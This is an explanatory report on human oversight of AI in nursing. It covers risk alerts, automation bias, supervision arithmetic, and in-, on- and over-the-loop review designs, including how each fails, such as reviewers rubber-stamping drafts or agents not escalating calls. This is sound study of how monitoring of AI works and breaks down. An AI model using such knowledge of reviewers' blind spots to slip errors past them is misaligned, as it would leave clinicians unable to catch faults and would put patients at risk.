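# Human Oversight of AI in Nursing: Supervised Augmentation or Replacement of Professional Judgement

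## Nursing judgement, AI tools and the meaning of supervision

Human oversight of AI in nursing means that a nurse checks a system's output about a patient, corrects or discards it if it is wrong, and still decides on the care. Hospitals now run many such systems at once, some to estimate which patients will deteriorate and others to write notes or phone patients at home. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, describes "AI" as primarily a marketing term, but one that now generally means software that finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to classify, predict or generate content.

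Nursing leaders tend to welcome AI tools on the condition that the tools augment nurses' work and leave ethical reasoning and the understanding of the patient to the nurse. Three leaders of the University of Pennsylvania's nursing school took this view in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the university, and listed work that AI could realistically take over, such as documentation, supplies and scheduling. It is an open question whether a nurse in that position supervises the software or merely signs off on its output, and the answer depends first on what her judgement consists of.

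### The nursing process and one patient

Nurses learn a standard sequence for planning care, the nursing process. StatPearls (2025), an online medical reference work, traces it to the nurse Ida Jean Orlando in 1958. The American Nurses Association's *The Nursing Process* sets out the steps with a hospital patient in pain as the example:

1. **Assessment.** The nurse gathers information: the physical signs of pain, and also that the patient will not eat or get out of bed.
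2. **Diagnosis.** She forms a judgement about how the patient is responding to his condition. The pain has made him anxious, and lying still puts him at risk of a chest infection. A doctor's diagnosis would name the disease.
3. **Planning.** She sets goals that she can measure, such as moving from bed to chair three times a day.
4. **Intervention** (the association's word is implementation). She and her colleagues carry out the plan and record it.
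5. **Evaluation.** She checks whether the plan is working and changes it if not.

The formal standards of the American Nurses Association list six components, because they count the choice of outcomes separately from planning.

Suppose a man of 68 is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. His nurse records 19 breaths a minute, a pulse of 88, and normal blood pressure, temperature and oxygen levels. Recording these vital signs is a task with a fixed procedure, and a colleague or a bedside sensor should get the same figures. But yesterday he took 14 breaths a minute and joked with the man in the next bed. Today he is pale and clammy, has left his lunch, and says he does not feel right. The nurse concludes that he is getting worse and calls a doctor, although every number is within its normal range. This is a clinical judgement, in which a professional uses observation, records,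 knowledge and the patient's own account to conclude what the patient needs.

Researchers have tried to identify how nurses recognise early that a patient is deteriorating. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies from general wards and sorted the triggers of nurses' worry into 37 signs under 10 headings. The signs include slightly faster breathing than the day before, clammy skin, a patient saying he feels unwell, and a nurse's conviction, which she cannot explain, that something is wrong. Worry could come before any change in vital signs. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, cite a review at a single hospital in which worry with no measured trigger prompted nearly a quarter of calls to the emergency response team.

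Most of the reviewed studies asked nurses what had worried them or analysed calls for help, so they cannot show how often nurses worried about a patient who was fine. Douw and colleagues also found it unclear whether patients do better when hospitals accept worry as a reason to call for help.

Tasks and judgement are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. A nurse may notice that a patient's skin is clammy because she is holding his wrist to take his pulse. If a sensor takes the pulse instead, she loses that opportunity to exercise judgement.

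### Fixed charts and learned models

Hospitals scored patients for risk long before they bought AI. Experts decide in advance how many points each abnormal sign earns on a fixed scoring chart, so anyone can redo the sum by hand. Britain's National Early Warning Score 2 adds up points across several vital signs, and the man on the surgical ward scores zero on it. The Australian chart Between the Flags instead triggers a response when any single sign crosses a limit. Byrne and colleagues describe a Queensland chart on which a score of 3 may prompt the nurse to repeat the measurements within an hour and a score of 8 requires an emergency call.

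Developers build a learned model, by contrast, from the records of thousands of past patients with known outcomes. A computer adjusts the weight of each item in the record until the model's predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then calculates a probability for each new patient, and the hospital chooses the probability at which an alert appears. Wells and Park exclude two well-known charts, the Modified Early Warning Score and the Braden scale for pressure sores, from their inventory of AI because experts set the criteria and no model learned them from data.

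Learned models can use far more information than a chart. A nurse in an article from the University of California says one screens out emergency patients who are not seriously at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so staff need not put everyone through a laborious protocol. However, she cannot redo the model's calculation herself. Models also lack some of the information she has. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy professor at Berkeley, points out in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that most models work from the electronic record, which often omits how a patient walks or answers questions. If nobody records that a patient is clammy and has gone quiet, neither the chart nor the model can take it into account.

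### The tools of one shift

Wells and Park open with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who encounters at least eight kinds of AI between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. The main kinds give her quite different outputs.

| Tool | What the nurse receives |
|---|---|
| Risk score | A number, colour or flag for a danger such as sepsis or a fall |
| Wearable sensor | A notice that a patient's vital signs have changed |
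| Camera monitoring | A warning about movement or breathing in a room she is not in |
| Drafted note or handover | A summary of the patient to correct and sign, or to pass to the next shift |
| Drafted patient message | A reply to a patient's written question, to edit and send |
| Staffing schedule | Her own shifts, and how many colleagues she will have |
| Telephone or screen agent | The results of a conversation that software has held with her patient |

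The drafting tools and many of the conversational ones run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and write answers, summaries and drafts.

Some of these tools are already common. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 Black Book Research poll of 202 American nurses, in which 77% used AI within electronic records and decision support, 66% used predictive risk alerts, 59% used staffing algorithms and 51% used software that listens and drafts notes. A poll that small gives only a rough idea of national use. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that HCA Healthcare, a hospital chain, says it uses the scheduling program Timpani in more than 130 hospitals.

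*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier review of 93 studies of AI in nursing. Most of the studies described tools still in development, and only 7% tested a tool in a real clinical setting.

The table also mixes drafted notes, which the nurse can correct before anyone acts on them, with schedules, which have usually taken effect by the time she sees them. The composite nurse spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override her schedule, and finds no one.

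### Augmentation, replacement and the cases between

*Supervised augmentation* means that an AI system does part of a task while a named professional checks its work and keeps the decision. A note drafted by AI fits this definition if the nurse reads it. *Replacement* means that a system's output takes effect without a professional's judgement on the case, or that a hospital removes a post because the system does the work. Either can happen without the other. Scientific American describes a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, which counts as replacement even if nobody loses a job. Physician associations have objected to the removal of human oversight.

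Supervision comes in degrees. A person may approve each output before it takes effect (human in the loop), monitor the system as it acts and step in when exceptions arise (human on the loop), or set the system's limits and review its overall results (human over the loop).

Many arrangements fall between augmentation and replacement. Hospitals often require two nurses to independently check a high-risk drug such as insulin. If software takes over the second check, a nurse still approves every dose, and the hospital can truthfully say that a human decides. But the hospital has removed one of two human judgements, and the remaining nurse may rely on the software and check less carefully.

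The other common arrangement leaves one nurse supervising work that several used to do. Suppose four nurses each telephoned ten patients a day before a procedure, and a software agent now makes all forty calls while one nurse reviews them. In an eight-hour shift she has twelve minutes per patient if she does nothing else. If the hospital gives her two hours for the reviews, she has three minutes per patient. As that time shrinks, at some point she is no longer making a judgement on each case.

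At Mount Sinai hospital in New York, an AI telephone agent called Sofiya calls patients before heart procedures. The unit's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, which is roughly nine hours a week, or about a quarter of one full-time post. A nurse there with 37 years' experience testified that nurses must still check Sofiya's work, and it is unclear whether the 200 hours account for the time this takes.

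Even when a hospital cuts nursing posts, it can be hard to tell whether AI has replaced the nurses. In July 2026 Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, laid off 12 nurses who reviewed records to show insurers that care was necessary. It had introduced paperwork software from Datavant a few months earlier. In Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*, the nurses say AI replaced them, and Thubron states this as fact in the headline of *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. Montefiore denies it and calls the software a nonclinical program. The timing fits the nurses' account, but it does not show why the hospital cut the posts or who now makes the judgements that the nurses made.

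### How often an alert is right

A nurse who supervises a risk score needs to know how it fails, and three measures describe that. Suppose a model watches 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate. (The figures are invented.)

| | Deteriorates | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert appears, here 40 of 50 (80%). *Specificity* is the share of stable patients for whom it does not appear, here 855 of 950 (90%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135 (about 30%). A vendor can make the model look good by quoting only the first two figures, even though about seven in ten of the alerts nurses receive are false.

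Positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. On a healthier ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of alerts are true. Raising the alert threshold usually reduces false alerts but means more deteriorating patients are missed. Keeping it low risks *alert fatigue*, in which staff become less responsive to alerts after many have been false or useless.

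Hospital staff seldom have all these counts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. If his impression is right, the positive predictive value is about 50%. His estimate can't be used to calculate sensitivity, because it doesn't include the patients whom the system missed.

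### Automation bias and reliance

People who work with an automated aid make mistakes they would not make alone. Researchers first described this in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the flying to reduce human error. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA named the tendency *automation bias*, which means favouring an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. An automated recommendation is any alert, score, draft or advice that software presents to a person. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors: missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an *error of omission*) and following a wrong recommendation (an *error of commission*).

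Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flight task with 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. On six events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The second figure has no comparison group because students without the aid received no such instructions.

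Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 81% when it was 94%, yet they followed its bad instructions anyway. Having a low opinion of a system therefore does not protect against automation bias. The participants were students working at a screen with nobody's safety at stake, so the effect may differ in size among nurses.

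Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Instructions meant to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found that link only after the fact, and careful pilots may simply also feel more responsible. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later measured both kinds of error with prescribing software. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that LLMs make the bias more likely because fluent writing conveys more confidence than the content deserves, though the studies it covers did not test this directly.

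The opposite act is an *override*, a clinician's decision to dismiss or act against a recommendation. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described one to Scientific American. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and feared that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, so he refused, going against the charge nurse as well as the alert. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The account is Hart's own, and the hospital declined to discuss the case.

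*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong recommendations, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. Supervision aims for *calibrated reliance*, which avoids both. A hospital cannot tell whether nurses' reliance is calibrated from how often they override recommendations. Of the 135 alerts in the table, 95 were false. A nurse who dismissed exactly those 95 would have an override rate of 70% and perfect calibration. A nurse who dismissed 95 alerts at random would have the same rate, but would have dismissed the alerts for about 28 of the 40 patients who were getting worse.

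## The argument for augmenting nurses rather than replacing them

Researchers and professional bodies in nursing make the case for supervised augmentation in nearly the same words. In *ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Contemporary Nursing*, a 2026 review in the *Journal of Clinical Nursing*, Uchmanowicz, Aldossary and colleagues conclude that LLMs work best as "auxiliary tools that augment rather than replace professional nursing judgement". They want nurses to treat anything an LLM writes as a preliminary draft and verify it before using it. The review covers work published between January 2019 and March 2026. It includes expert commentaries as well as original studies, and specialists summarised each area in prose without pooling the results, so the conclusion rests partly on other experts' existing opinions.

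The American Nurses Association took the same position four years earlier. *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) quotes the association's code of ethics, which describes technologies as "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill". Under the code, nurses remain accountable even when the technology fails. Yet the association also lists feeding, washing, diagnostics and titrating medication among the work that AI could assist with or take over. Titrating a drug means adjusting the dose to the patient's response, which often takes clinical judgement, so the position allows AI a larger role than its wording suggests.

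On 22 April 2026 the American Nurses Association convened invited experts from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy. Its consensus findings, released in May, list overreliance on AI outputs and unclear liability among the main risks (American Nurses Association, 2026). The association's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* states that "AI must support, not replace, professional nursing judgment". *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* reports that the group wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions (Pennic, 2026). The findings record what the participants agreed on and are not the results of a study.

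The American Academy of Nursing's position statement *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which the academy's board approved in February 2026, asks for AI to "support, rather than supplant" human wisdom and nurses' judgement. The academy also wants every organisation's AI policies to include human-in-the-loop standards. It hopes that chatbots will handle routine tasks and free nurses for complex care, but they will not free nurses if a nurse must approve every reply.

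*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union National Nurses United believes AI systems raise false alarms, miss problems that nurses would notice and carry biases that harm patients from underserved communities. The union does not rule out that AI could help its members.

The shared argument rests on five premises:

1. Models fail more often when a case is complex or the data are sparse.
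2. Nurses perceive things that the record lacks.
3. Someone must be answerable for each decision.
4. Care is partly a relationship between people.
5. A supervising nurse will catch the system's errors.

The first four could all be true even if supervision made no patient safer. Supervision can improve safety only if nurses catch errors, and only measurement can show whether they do.

### Hard cases and missing information

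Uchmanowicz and colleagues found that LLMs perform markedly worse in complex cases and those with little data. They also found that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, remain frequent enough to matter clinically. The review spans seven years of rapid development, so the size of the gap in current models is uncertain.

Complex cases are hard for nurses too, so the finding favours supervision only if nurses do better than the model on the same cases. It would equally support a system that handles easy cases alone and passes hard ones to a nurse, provided the system can distinguish between them.

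There is stronger support for the claim that nurses notice more than the record contains, as the nurse of the clammy, quiet man on the surgical ward did. As an example of what records can conceal, the American Academy of Nursing describes a widely used model that selected patients for extra care and treated past health costs as a measure of illness. Because Black patients had received less care, their costs were lower, and the model gave them the same risk level as white patients who were less sick.

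A nurse who examined one of those patients might have seen how ill he was, but would not have seen it from his score alone. The premise therefore supports keeping nurses with patients. It gives much less support to having one nurse review forty telephone calls from the software's summaries, because she then has little information that the software lacks.

Hospitals can also narrow the gap by recording more of what nurses notice. The academy notes that some listening systems require nurses to say their observations aloud, and it wants researchers to study how this changes the encounter with the patient.

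### Accountability and human contact

Nurses' accountability is clearer in the code of ethics than in law. Pennic describes the division of liability between the nurse, the hospital and the developer as dangerously ambiguous. Nurses fear for their licences if AI contributes to a bad outcome. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

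Somebody must answer for a decision, but that does not mean it should be the nurse. She did not choose the software, and she may have three minutes to check its output. Legislators could make the hospital or the developer liable instead. The academy mentions a proposal for "digital boards" that would license AI systems and handle discipline and liability, much as state boards do for clinicians. Under such a scheme, someone could remain responsible without a clinician approving every decision.

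Accountability also means little if the nurse cannot find out why a model produced its output. Pennic reports that the 2026 group considers opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability. In 2022 the American Nurses Association called it unrealistic to expect transparency from many record systems, because vendors treat the algorithms as trade secrets and most people could not follow them anyway. If hospitals applied the newer principle strictly, they would have to withdraw many of the learned models nurses already use.

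The argument from human contact does not depend on how accurate a system is. The American Nurses Association warned in 2022 that if machines fed patients or gave them medicines, nurses might touch patients less often, and patients might then feel less cared for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to have little effect on nursing jobs because people want a deep connection with a person. Mensik Kennedy, writing as the association's president, quotes him with approval in *Tech trials*.

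Supervising software takes time that nurses could spend with patients. The fictional nurse in Wells and Park's report spends much of her shift at a screen, checking AI summaries and orders for errors, which keeps her in the loop but away from the bedside. If human contact matters most, a hospital might do better to automate some paperwork completely so that nurses can return to their patients.

### Whether nurses catch the errors

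ANA-New York advises nurses to question an AI output that does not seem "quite right", as they would question an inappropriate order. This works only if the nurse can notice the error, and a fluent handover summary that leaves out an allergy may look fine.

The experts the association convened share this worry. Meadowlands Media's *ANA Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on AI in Healthcare* quotes their concern that poorly designed or rushed tools may weaken nurses' ability to "see the whole patient, question outputs and exercise professional reasoning". The group gives nurses final authority but fears that such tools may make them less able to use it.

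Marc Benoy, who oversees nursing informatics at Summa Health in Ohio, connects overtrust in AI to training. He says in *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that nurses overtrust a system more easily when they do not understand how it reaches its conclusions. Experts cited by the University of Minnesota warn that overreliance could gradually erode nurses' judgement. If so, nurses might catch fewer errors after several years with a system than at the start.

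The professional bodies' main remedy is AI literacy. It may help, but a warning alone did not stop the students in Skitka's study from following their aid's mistakes.

### The case for letting a system act alone

Someone could accept that nurses notice more than AI systems do and that patients value them, and still object to supervision. If a system is right more often than the nurse when the two disagree, the nurse's corrections make its work worse on average. In some experiments with physicians, a model alone has outscored physicians who used it. A hospital that required human approval under those conditions would accept more mistakes in exchange for reassurance.

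The present division of work is not permanent either. Dillard-Wright and Smith, in *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing*, note that stethoscopes were once reserved for doctors and that the law used to bar nurses from drawing blood. In those cases, though, the work passed to another professional who could be held accountable for it.

Checking also takes up some or all of the time that automation saves. Suppose a nurse needs three minutes to write a note and one minute to check a draft. Over 1,000 notes, the software saves her 33 of 50 hours. If a proper check means going back through the patient's chart and takes three minutes, the software saves no time. The hospital then has a reason to prefer quick checks, which catch fewer errors. The academy warns that documentation tools and alerts can "shift invisible labor to nurses", and a hospital may not count that labor when it reports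 the savings.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to automate. Dillard-Wright and Smith cite a 2023 estimate that AI could save American healthcare $360 billion a year. In 2024, Quartz reported that the website of Hippocratic AI, a company that sells software agents to talk with patients, compared an agent at $9 an hour with a nurse at $90. Popular Science's *Silicon Valley wants to deploy AI nursebots to handle your care* put nurses' average pay at $38.74 an hour, which is about four times the agent's price rather than ten. Employing a nurse costs more than the wage, so the true ratio may lie somewhere between the two.

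Even at the lower figure, supervision need not cancel the saving. If an hour of the agent's work replaces an hour of work by a nurse earning $40, fifteen minutes of her review raises the agent's hourly cost from $9 to $19. The saving would disappear only if she spent more than 46 minutes reviewing each hour of the agent's work. A hospital can therefore easily afford light supervision, but each extra minute of review reduces the saving.

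### Claims made for "AI nurses"

Companies and officials have claimed that AI agents offer much more than low cost. When Hippocratic AI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced their partnership in 2024, Fox Business' *Nvidia announces AI-powered health care 'agents' that outperform nurses* reported the claim that Hippocratic's agents did better than nurses on video calls. According to Quartz, Hippocratic cited a survey in which its agents scored higher than nurses on bedside manner and education and slightly lower on satisfaction. Hippocratic was promoting its own product, and a pleasant manner on a call does not show that an agent can recognise a patient who is getting worse.

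Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, told senators at his confirmation hearing that "you cannot distinguish" one clinic's AI nurses from a human being. Mills Rodrigo reports that he also said they could give diagnoses "as good as any doctor". KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* reports his promise that AI nurses can give rural patients "concierge care", the personal service that some patients pay extra for.

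Mehmet Oz leads the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes. NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026) reports his view that AI avatars are the best way to help some rural communities. He also suggested that software could interpret ultrasound scans of pregnant women and report whether the child was healthy, without a doctor seeing the image. This would replace professional judgement if nobody else reviewed the scan. His agency later told NPR that he meant tools that extend the reach of licensed clinicians rather than replace them.

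These proposals deserve serious consideration where no nurse is available. More than 190 rural hospitals in the United States, about a tenth of the total, closed between 2005 and early 2024. For someone who lives hours from a clinic, an agent that is usually right could be better than no care at all. A rule that a nurse must approve every output would leave that person without even the agent's help.

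But an agent can also be worse than nothing. If software wrongly tells a pregnant woman that her child is well, she may not make the long drive she would otherwise have made. Few researchers have measured how often the benefit would outweigh such harm. KFF Health News cites a paper that found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare between 2010 and April 2025, few of which analysed implementation or outcomes. Qian Huang, a rural-health researcher at East Tennessee State University, adds that developers usually test the technology at large academic hospitals and train it on data from urban patients.

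Carrie Henning-Smith, who studies rural health at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that avatars would remove trust and continuity from care. She fears a "two-tiered system" in which people with resources see clinicians and others see software. She also pointed out that many rural areas lack reliable broadband, so the people who most need an agent may have the most trouble using it.

Critics also dispute that the nurse shortage is a given. Wells and Park call it a myth. Dillard-Wright and Smith ask whether staffing software addresses a shortage of workers or a hospital's wish to spend less on them. National Nurses United wants hospitals to employ more nurses and a federal law to limit patients per nurse. These arguments don't help a patient who needs advice tonight, but they do matter to how the government spends the $50 billion in its rural health programme, since money for AI agents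 could instead pay for staff.

In 2025 Oregon banned nonhuman entities from using the title "nurse", under a law that Mensik Kennedy helped to draft. The ban stops companies from calling their software a nurse, but it does not by itself restrict what the software does.

### Augmentation as a name for staff cuts

A hospital can cut some staff and describe the change as support for those who remain. In November 2026 a Mercy Health hospital in Springfield, Ohio, was phasing out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms and notify staff in emergencies. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the new technology would "support more direct, responsive patient care".

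The technicians the hospital is removing are not nurses, but they helped nurses, so the change affects nurses' work. The new system sends data directly to caregivers, so nurses may now receive alerts that a technician would have recognised as false. Truthdig reported that managers at Montefiore, by contrast, deny that software replaced the nurses laid off there.

Hospitals can also cut the nursing time each patient gets without laying anyone off. Mensik Kennedy warns that they may try to recover the cost of an AI system by giving each nurse more patients. Oz has said that AI could multiply doctors' reach fivefold or more. At fivefold, a doctor who now sees 20 patients a day would be responsible for 100. The doctor's name could still be on every decision, but an eight-hour day would leave less than five minutes for each patient.

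At the American Nurses Association (ANA) assembly in June 2025, some members urged the association to reject any AI that "undermines safe staffing or justifies reduced human presence". The *Report of the ANA Professional Policy Committee* (2025) records that comment, but the recommendation that follows calls for guidelines to protect nurses' role, their judgement and their relationship with patients, and does not mention staffing. Without a limit on patients per nurse, a hospital can follow those guidelines and still leave nurses too little time to supervise the AI.

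### When supervision reduces errors

Suppose the nurse does have time. Whether she makes the results more accurate depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. Out of *N* recommendations, the system gets *N* × *e* wrong, and she repairs *N* × *e* × *c* of those. It gets *N* × (1 − *e*) right, and she spoils *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f* of those. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if she repairs more than she spoils:

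*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Take a nurse who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of right outputs. These numbers, like all those in the examples below, are illustrative. For 1,000 recommendations:

| System's error rate | Errors without her | She repairs | She spoils | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 24 |

The same nurse, working with the same care, reduces the errors of the less accurate system but more than doubles those of the better one. Her review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the system's error rate is *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors she catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. That rate is about 3.2% here. Even if she caught every error of the better system, she would correct 10 and introduce about 20.

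More than half of the nurse's overrides must be right for them to correct more errors than they introduce. When the system has a 5% error rate, 30 of her 49 overrides are right, or 61%. When the error rate is 1%, only 6 of about 26 are right, or 23%. This percentage is the positive predictive value of her overrides. It falls as the system's errors become rarer, just as an alert's positive predictive value falls on a ward with healthier patients.

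The effect of supervision also depends on how many errors the nurse catches. In Skitka's study, students noticed about 59% of the events that their aid missed but resisted only about 35% of its wrong instructions. Nurses may do better or worse, but a nurse who caught 35% of the 5% system's errors would correct about 17 and introduce 19, so her supervision would do slightly more harm than good.

As AI systems improve, the share of errors a nurse catches and the share of correct outputs she overrides are both likely to change. A nurse who seldom sees an error may check less carefully and miss more of the errors that occur. She may also trust the system more and override fewer correct outputs. A hospital that measures only how many errors she catches will not know whether her oversight helps overall, because it is not counting the correct outputs she overrides.

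The formula also leaves out the nurse's time. If each check takes one minute, 1,000 checks take nearly 17 hours. With the 5% system, the checks reduce the number of errors by 11, which works out to about an hour and a half of nursing time for each.

So far every mistake counts equally, but some do much more harm than others. Let *w* be the harm of an uncorrected error divided by the harm of a wrong override. The condition becomes:

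*w* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system with the 1% error rate reports 1,000 patients as free of sepsis, its 10 errors are missed cases, and each wrong override by the nurse leads to one unnecessary blood test. If a missed case does ten times the harm of a test, her 6 corrections prevent 60 units of harm and her 20 wrong overrides cause 20. Supervision is then worthwhile, although it still increases the number of errors. The benefit and harm would be equal if a missed case did about 3.3 times the harm of a test.

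With the same weights, the nurse's dismissals can also cause more harm than they prevent. Suppose the 5% system issues 1,000 sepsis alerts, of which 50 are false. She dismisses 30 of the false alerts, which spares 30 patients a needless test, but she also dismisses 19 true alerts for patients who have sepsis. Her dismissals prevent 30 units of harm and cause 190.

Real alerts are seldom that accurate. In the earlier example of deteriorating patients, about 70% were false. A nurse with the same catch and override rates would then dismiss 420 false alerts and 6 true ones, preventing 420 units of harm and causing 60. A hospital could reasonably let nurses dismiss alerts from such a system on their own judgement, but ask for a second opinion before they dismiss one from a system that is almost always right.

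## The forms human oversight can take

Hospitals can arrange supervision in many ways, one of which is to ask for a second opinion before a nurse dismisses a very reliable alert. The choice determines how many AI outputs a nurse sees, how soon she sees them and what she can still change. Even a careful nurse cannot prevent a medication error if she first sees the output after the patient has gone home with the wrong tablets.

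Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. A person takes part in each decision if their judgement could prevent harm, and only monitors the system if the risk is low. In their clinical trial examples, a researcher confirms an AI's selection of patients, while software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes unclear ones to a person.

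The terms are not yet standard. Kandikatla and Radeljić also describe a "human in command", who has final authority over the whole system. This definition resembles human over the loop, but in their example a researcher approves individual predictions, which is closer to human in the loop.

### In, on and over the loop

A nurse is in the loop when software drafts replies to patients' messages and she must approve each one before it is sent. The time needed rises with the number of messages. At one minute each, approving 120 replies takes two hours. Approval also causes delay, which Kandikatla and Radeljić see as a drawback in emergencies.

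Reviewers typically fail by approving drafts without really reading them. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that this becomes more likely as a system improves, because the reviewer is watching for rare errors. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than half an hour.

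A nurse is "on the loop" when an agent telephones patients by itself and she takes over the calls it can't handle. Hippocratic AI has described a model inside its telephone agent that determines when a human nurse should step in. The nurse's time on this work depends on how many calls reach her. If the agent hands over 12 of 400 calls and each takes ten minutes, she spends two hours on them. She can't choose when those calls come, so the hospital has to keep someone free to take them.

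The typical failure here is that the agent does not hand the call over to a nurse because it has not recognised the problem. HCN's *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Healthcare*, a digest of a nursing journal's overview, gives the example of a patient who says "I'm fine" when her tone and the sounds in the background suggest that she isn't. A handover can also go wrong if the nurse joins the call without knowing what the patient has already told the agent.

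Nurses are over the loop when they sit on a committee that sets the alert threshold for a falls model and compares its alerts with actual falls each month. This might take a few hours a month, however many patients the model scores. This form of oversight typically fails by being too slow, because the committee learns of a fault only after patients have fallen. The committee can also miss poor results on one ward when the average across wards is good.

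However, some faults are visible only at this level. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic records. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and hospitals had been using it routinely without recognising this. A nurse who sees one alert at a time cannot count the patients who should have had an alert but did not.

Most hospitals will therefore need more than one form of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes people who correct single outputs, developers who look for trends and redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce laws and contracts. These groups have to talk to each other. If a nurse adds a missing allergy to a handover summary and tells nobody, the software will probably leave out the next patient's allergy too.

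### Who judges first, and how soon

A nurse can read the software's conclusion before or after she reaches her own. *Augmentation or erosion?* favours clinicians forming their own view first and then treating the output as one more piece of evidence. For example, a hospital could ask a nurse to record how worried she is about a patient before she sees the risk score. That would take a few seconds, and any disagreement would be informative because the score could not have influenced her. Nobody has tested whether this practice makes clinicians more accurate.

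It also doesn't suit every tool. If a nurse had to compose her own note before seeing the draft, the draft would save her no time. In Adam Hart's emergency department, the sepsis alert had already become an order before he examined the patient.

The next choice is whether someone reviews the output live or later. Live review gives the most protection but saves the least time, so it suits early tests. In the clinic study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, for example, a physician watched the conversations and could stop them. Alan, a French health insurer, instead had a physician rate its chatbot Mo's replies within 15 minutes. That is probably soon enough to correct poor advice about a rash, but it may be too late if the chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest.

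A system can also abstain, doing part of the work and leaving the rest to a person. For example, g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, interviews patients but gives them no individual medical advice. Handover rules involve the same trade-off as an alert threshold. An agent that refers every mention of pain to the nurse will miss little but save the nurse little time.

### Reading every call or only some

Suppose an agent makes 400 calls a day, 8 of which contain a serious problem, and a nurse needs three minutes to read each transcript. Software flags a tenth of the calls, and the flagged calls include 6 of the 8 problems. (The figures are illustrative.)

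| What the nurse reads | Time per day | Serious problems in what she reads |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 transcripts | 20 hours | 8 |
| The 40 flagged transcripts | 2 hours | 6 |
| The 40 flagged and 18 of the other 360 | 2 hours 54 minutes | 6, and a seventh about once in ten days |

Twenty hours of reading would fill two and a half shifts, and few people would stay alert throughout. If nurses reading every transcript noticed only 70% of the problems, they would find 5.6 a day. A nurse who read just the 40 flagged transcripts with full attention would find 6. On these assumptions, reading only the flagged transcripts takes less time and is slightly safer. But if the flags caught only 4 of the 8 problems, reading everything would be safer.

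The hospital needs the nurse to check a sample of 18 unflagged transcripts to learn what the flags miss, even though it takes her about nine hours of reading to find one extra problem. Since she reads one unflagged transcript in 20, each problem she finds there suggests that there are about 20 in the whole unflagged pile. Without the sample, the hospital would know only about the 6 problems found each day and might assume there were no others.

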